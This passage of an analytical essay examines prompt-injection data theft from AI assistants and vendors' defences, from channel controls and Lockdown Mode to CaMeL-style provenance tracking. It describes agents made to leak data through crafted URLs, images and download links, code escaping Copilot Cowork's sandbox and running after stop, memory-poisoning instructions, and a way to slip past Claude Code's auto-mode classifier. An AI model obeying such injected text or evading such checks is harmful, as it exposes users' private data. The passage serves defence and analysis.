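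Atlassian lets a company's administrators turn off web search in its assistant, Rovo, but PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* found that this did not stop Rovo from contacting outside websites. The setting removed the search tool but left the tool that opens the results, which accepted any address, including one that Rovo had just composed from the company's documents. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May 2026 and published it in August, when Atlassian still had not fixed it. Atlassian did fix a separate flaw that Varonis published the same month, which allowed a single link to make Rovo's web research agent send company data to an outside site (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*).

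Another common control is to require the user's approval before the agent does anything that could send data out. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks, will ask before sending an email. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported in May 2026 that Cowork skipped this step if the recipient was the user. Such an email could still leak data, even though nobody else received it, because it could contain images from outside websites. The user's mail program would request those images when the user opened the email, and the requests could carry data to those sites.

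Cowork could also create links that let anyone who has them download a file without a password. Injected text could make Cowork put such a link in an image address, and the attacker could use it to download the whole document. A channel that carries only a few dozen characters can therefore be enough to steal a large file.

### Cutting off the network

A vendor can block network access altogether instead of judging individual addresses. Many agents run the code they write in a sandbox, and if the sandbox has no network access, the code can't send data directly to an attacker. This works only if the isolation holds, and it failed in one of the ReLeak attacks. In August 2026, PromptArmor described code that got past the network restrictions of Copilot Cowork's sandbox and kept running after the user pressed the stop button. A sandbox also restricts only what runs inside it. If the agent has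 a browser or an email tool outside the sandbox, the code can pass its results to the model, which can send them with that tool.

Programmers often need their agent to have network access so that it can download software libraries or look up documentation. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, therefore has a setting that lets users turn on internet access, list the permitted domains and restrict the types of request. Allowing only requests that read pages does not prevent theft, because the address can contain the stolen data. All of Claude's requests to Paul's site were requests to read pages. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the Codex setting now carries an "Elevated Risk" label.

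The same announcement, on 13 February 2026, introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that cuts ChatGPT off from much of the outside world. OpenAI first offered it to organisations and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored, so "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network". A hostile page could still cause ChatGPT to spell out a name by opening one stored page after another, but the attacker would not see which pages it had opened. This closes the channel that remains when an agent chooses among approved addresses on the live web. However, pages may be out of date or missing.

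The help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists what the setting changes and what it leaves alone.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies only |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not show images or retrieve them from the web |
| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window | The user can't approve network access |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, though the user can still upload files |
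| Apps on personal and self-serve Business accounts | No live access to outside services and no changes to data in them, where these conflict with the mode's protections |
| Apps in workspaces run by an administrator | The administrator decides which apps and actions to allow |
| Memory, uploaded files and shared conversations | No change |
| Codex | No change to network access |

Apps are the largest remaining gap for companies. Suppose Ruth's administrator turns on Lockdown Mode but lets ChatGPT read her mail and post comments on the company's public software projects. The hostile invoice email can still reach the model, and if the model obeys it, ChatGPT can post the door code in a public comment that the attacker can read. No request goes to a suspicious address. OpenAI advises administrators to allow actions that change data only if they are confident that no attacker can see the result.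 It considers read-only actions less risky as a channel for leaking data, but warns that they supply the private information an attacker might want.

OpenAI writes that data theft may still be possible through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The user can also switch the mode off for a single chat, which restores live browsing and the other blocked features.

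## Who accepts channel controls as a fix, and on what grounds

OpenAI states on its help page that Lockdown Mode does not stop injections from appearing in what ChatGPT reads. The mode is still worth having if one accepts this argument:

1. Theft needs a path by which the data leaves.
2. The vendor can list those paths and close them.
3. The product stays useful afterwards.

If all three premises hold, the vendor can prevent the theft even though an attacker can still fool the model. Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that stolen data needs a path out. People disagree about whether a vendor can close every path, what drawbacks that would have, and whether theft is the only problem that needs fixing.

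### Does theft need a path out?

This is close to true by definition, but some paths are very narrow. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes the narrowest possible one. If an attacker can observe whether an agent has called a certain tool, injected text can leak a single bit by controlling whether the agent calls it.

Data can also leak through the user. Suppose the hostile invoice contains a request for a reply, and the assistant drafts one with the door code near the bottom. In Outlook, the user has to approve and send whatever Copilot drafts. Microsoft considers this kind of approval a very effective protection, but it doesn't prevent the leak if Ruth sends the draft without reading to the end.

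Both examples of theft used a path. But the premise that theft needs a path holds only if "path" includes anything an outsider can observe, which makes the list of paths to close much longer.

### Can a vendor close every path?

Attackers can phrase an injection in endless ways, and Microsoft calls detecting injections with certainty an open research problem. But data leaves through software that engineers wrote, so they can add a rule there to block it. Microsoft calls such a rule a deterministic defence and distinguishes it from probabilistic ones, such as classifiers or better training, which only make an attack less likely to succeed.

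Willison thinks lowering the odds of a successful attack is not enough, because if a defence stops 99% of attacks, an attacker will find the other 1%. He was answering an article in The Economist that urged AI engineers to build in redundancy, as Victorian engineers did when they could not trust their iron. Redundancy works well against materials that fail at random, but an attacker keeps trying until something fails.

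Blocking every channel is difficult because products keep gaining features. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram showed that hidden text in a PDF could make the agent in Notion, a workplace notes program, put a company's client data in a web address and pass that address to the search tool. Willison suggested that Notion could stop the search tool from accepting addresses. But Notion also let its users connect services such as GitHub and Gmail, any of which might offer another way out, and he doubted that those users would understand the danger. In such a product, the vendor does not control the list of channels. ReLeak showed the same problem inside one company. Faisal observes that images, generated files and running code each gave Copilot a new way to leak data.

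A defender of channel controls can reply that vendors have been working in the wrong order. They could start with no outside communication and justify each exception, instead of adding features and then searching for leaks. A forgotten feature would then be closed by default. OpenAI comes close to this in Lockdown Mode, where it switches off some features because it can't give a firm guarantee about them.

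None of the attacks above refutes this reply in principle, but the reply depends on the software working, and the isolation of Copilot's code sandbox failed. Microsoft's handling of images is even less reassuring. In July 2025 the company wrote that it responds to a report by protecting against the whole class of issues, "including variants", and gave data theft through images as an example. But Bing was still relaying data from Copilot's images until November 2026.

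### Does the product stay useful?

Blocking outside images mostly fixes data theft through that channel. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains that Gemini does not display images from outside addresses, which makes EchoLeak's method of stealing data through images "not applicable to Gemini". Few people would give up an assistant because it doesn't display these images.

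Links are harder to do without. Gemini removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service considers suspicious, but an attacker can register a new domain that the service has no record of. In October 2025, Checkmarx, which sells security products, reported to Google that injected text could make Gemini show a link containing private data, which would leak if the user clicked it (*Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*). Google closed the report four days later as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", although in the reply that Checkmarx reprints, Google didn't mention feasibility and called the issue too minor to track as a security bug. Checkmarx found the refusal acceptable but thought that Google should warn users, since it had left them to manage the risk.

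OpenAI describes Lockdown Mode as "not necessary for most users", and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that the loss of features was worthwhile for people at higher risk. Willison inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. Under those settings, OpenAI relies first on training, which it says makes the model refuse in most of the attacks it knows about, and uses its check on web addresses as a backup.

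Vendors that want to keep a risky feature usually compromise by asking the user to confirm the action. Anthropic tested this on 1,053 paid software developers who were approving an AI agent's commands. Partway through each session, the testers replaced one command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, according to Willison, while Anthropic's automatic classifier would have blocked 89%. Anthropic published the figures to promote that classifier, and people may behave differently when handling office email than when programming. Even so, the figures suggest that adding a confirmation button does not close an exfiltration channel.

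### What the researchers accept

Willison called OpenAI's 2023 image check "half-baked", partly because he expected somebody to hide data in an address that looked safe. He wrote that Lockdown Mode "looks really good to me". Neither control changed the model. He liked that Lockdown Mode's rules are deterministic and that no AI system, which an attacker might also fool, decides how to apply them. He judges a control by whether it keeps data from getting out, at least for the user who turns the mode on.

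In the Superhuman case, Willison wrote that the "root cause" was the CSP rule that allowed images from a Google domain, which was the mistake Superhuman could correct. Someone who wants the model repaired would say the root cause was that the model followed instructions in a stranger's email.

Rehberger accepted Anthropic's "Show Image" button as a partial fix, though it closed the channel only to zero-click attacks. The button was still progress compared with OpenAI's response at the time. Embrace The Red noted that OpenAI had declined to fix the same flaw in ChatGPT, and Rehberger later recalled "little traction or appetite" there for dealing with it.

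Cato's researchers place the fault earlier in the attack. Ravia calls it an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. On this view, the failure in EchoLeak was that an outsider's email could direct Copilot to a company's secrets, which happened before any image appeared. Blocking exfiltration channels doesn't fix that fault, which helps explain why Cato concluded after ReLeak that "too little progress has been made".

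Cato sells AI security software, and Ravia's post recommends the company's own "guardrails". That is a reason for caution about the remedy, particularly as Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested. Ravia's diagnosis is better supported, because it is much the same as the confused deputy described by David C, who was writing for a government agency with nothing to sell. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, recommends both isolating untrusted text from private data and restricting output, so accepting Ravia's diagnosis doesn't mean giving up channel controls.

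### What the vendors claim

Microsoft calls prompt injection an "inherent risk" of current models and says it designs its systems so that a successful injection does no harm. It compares this approach with protections that leave memory errors in ordinary programs but make them much harder to exploit. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as stolen data. By that definition, blocking the exfiltration channel removes the vulnerability, and the engineer at Ruth's vendor was right to mark the report as fixed.

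Defining the flaw by its impact also lets a vendor decide there is nothing to fix. In 2025 Checkmarx showed Microsoft that images in Copilot Chat could be used to leak a developer's secret key. Microsoft replied that this was not a vulnerability, because it required several unusual actions by the user, did not happen reliably, and came with warnings.

Google claims that a channel control fixes data theft through images in Gemini, but it made no such claim when it released Antigravity, a programming environment, in November 2025. Willison relays one researcher's complaint that Google had classed data theft through images in Antigravity as "intended behavior". Rehberger's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, published on Embrace The Red, describes five flaws. He had reported weaknesses in May to Windsurf, whose code Google had licensed, and found that Antigravity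 still had them. Google then listed data theft through the agent among its "known issues", which meant that it was working on fixes and would not pay for further reports. In a discussion reproduced by Brian Lovin, Willison quotes Google's admission that the agent was cautious with sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement", so Google was relying on the model's judgement.

OpenAI says its rule for web addresses should prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address it opens. OpenAI claims to have fixed only that channel. The rule does not make the page trustworthy or free of hostile instructions, and OpenAI calls the wider problem ongoing work, "not a one-time fix". In March 2026, OpenAI compared an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software limits how much the worker can pay out. OpenAI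 also expects that a sufficiently intelligent model would resist such deception better than a person, but it is using controls now rather than waiting for such a model.

Anthropic has been much more cautious about some products than others. When it launched web_fetch, it warned developers of a "residual risk" and advised them to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. But in August 2026 it made auto mode the default in most Claude Code plans. Cat Wu of Anthropic had said that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and a colleague, Thariq Shihipar, joked that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta".

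Auto mode doesn't remove any part of the trifecta, and its classifier is a probabilistic defence. Willison wanted more independent evidence and suggested how an attacker might get past the classifier. The attacker could write software testing instructions that have the agent run a harmless-sounding program first, and that program could steal the data. Each step would look like normal work. Rehberger's successful attack on auto mode appeared later that month.

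Some vendors leave the problem to their customers. When Zenity Labs showed that a support ticket could make the programming tool Cursor leak a secret key, Cursor replied that this was a "known issue" and that users should connect only to services with trusted content. Following that advice would remove untrusted content from the trifecta but leave the exfiltration channels open. The advice is also hard to follow with a system meant to receive messages from the public.

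### Harm without theft

Even if Ruth's vendor stops all data from leaving the company, the hostile invoice can still lead her to pay a criminal by making the assistant tell her that her manager has approved the payment.

Businesses already use a milder version of this. Microsoft found 31 companies in 14 industries that hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button sent the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The instruction was meant to stay in the assistant's memory and bias its later advice, including on health and money.

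Injected text can also trigger actions. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that sends phishing links to the user's colleagues. The messages come from the user's account, so they pass the usual checks for forged email. CyberScoop reports that Pillar Security combined an injection with the file-creation permission of Google's Antigravity to run its own commands on a developer's computer. Google has since patched the flaw.

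Defenders of channel controls answer that false summaries and unwanted actions are different flaws from data theft. Channel controls were never supposed to stop false summaries, and a vendor can deal with unwanted actions separately, for example by not letting the assistant delete mail. That answer is fair if the vendor claims only to have fixed data theft, but not if it claims to have solved prompt injection.

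The two problems also overlap. An attacker who can run commands on Ruth's computer doesn't need the assistant's outbound channels, because the commands can open their own connection. And an instruction that enters the assistant's memory while those channels are blocked could still be there when Ruth unblocks them.

### Tracking where data came from

If the problem is that a stranger's text can direct what happens to private data, software could track which text came from strangers and which data is private. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built such a system, CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It extends Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models.

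Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to send the total of the latest invoice to the accounts department. CaMeL would proceed as follows:

1. A "privileged" model sees Ruth's request but none of her mail. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total and sends it to accounts.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To get the total, it gives the email to a "quarantined" model that has no tools and can only return the value requested.
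3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before the program uses a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the policy forbids the action, the interpreter blocks it or asks Ruth.

The hidden instructions reach only the quarantined model. It may well follow them, but it can't search for the door code or add an image to the answer, because the program has no step that does either. The labels protect against subtler attacks. If Ruth had asked the assistant to reply to whatever address the invoice gave, the label would show that the address came from an outsider, and a policy could stop the interpreter from sending confidential data there.

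Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, while the same kind of agent without a defence completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens.

In return, the design offers a guarantee rather than just a low attack success rate. The guarantee comes from the interpreter's rules, so a cleverer injection does not weaken it. But somebody has to write good policies, and if these require Ruth's permission too often, she may approve everything, as most of Anthropic's testers did. The design also suits some requests badly. For example, if Ruth says "do whatever Tom asks in his email", the privileged model can't plan the work without reading the email.

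Microsoft researchers developed a related system, FIDES, which labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. In 2025 Microsoft presented it as a foundation for future defences. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such an agent normally chooses each click after seeing the result of the last one. In this design, the privileged model instead writes a plan in advance, with branches for what might appear. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker who controls the screen's contents can still push the agent down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

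CaMeL's check before each tool call is a channel control, since it can block data regardless of what the models write. Unlike an allowlist, it can also use information about where the data came from. A policy could have blocked the upload in the Claude Cowork attack because the account key came from an untrusted document.

Separating the two models does more than a channel control. As in a parameterised query, the email's text can only fill a blank, so it can't determine the assistant's actions, even though neither model is any better at telling instructions from data.

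The quarantined model may still obey instructions in the invoice and return a false total, which the interpreter will deliver to accounts as Ruth asked. Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL does not prevent attacks that only falsify a summary. They also warn of covert channels, for example when the number of requests a program makes depends on a private value. CaMeL is therefore not a root-cause fix, and how well it contains an attack depends on its policies and its control of what outsiders can observe.
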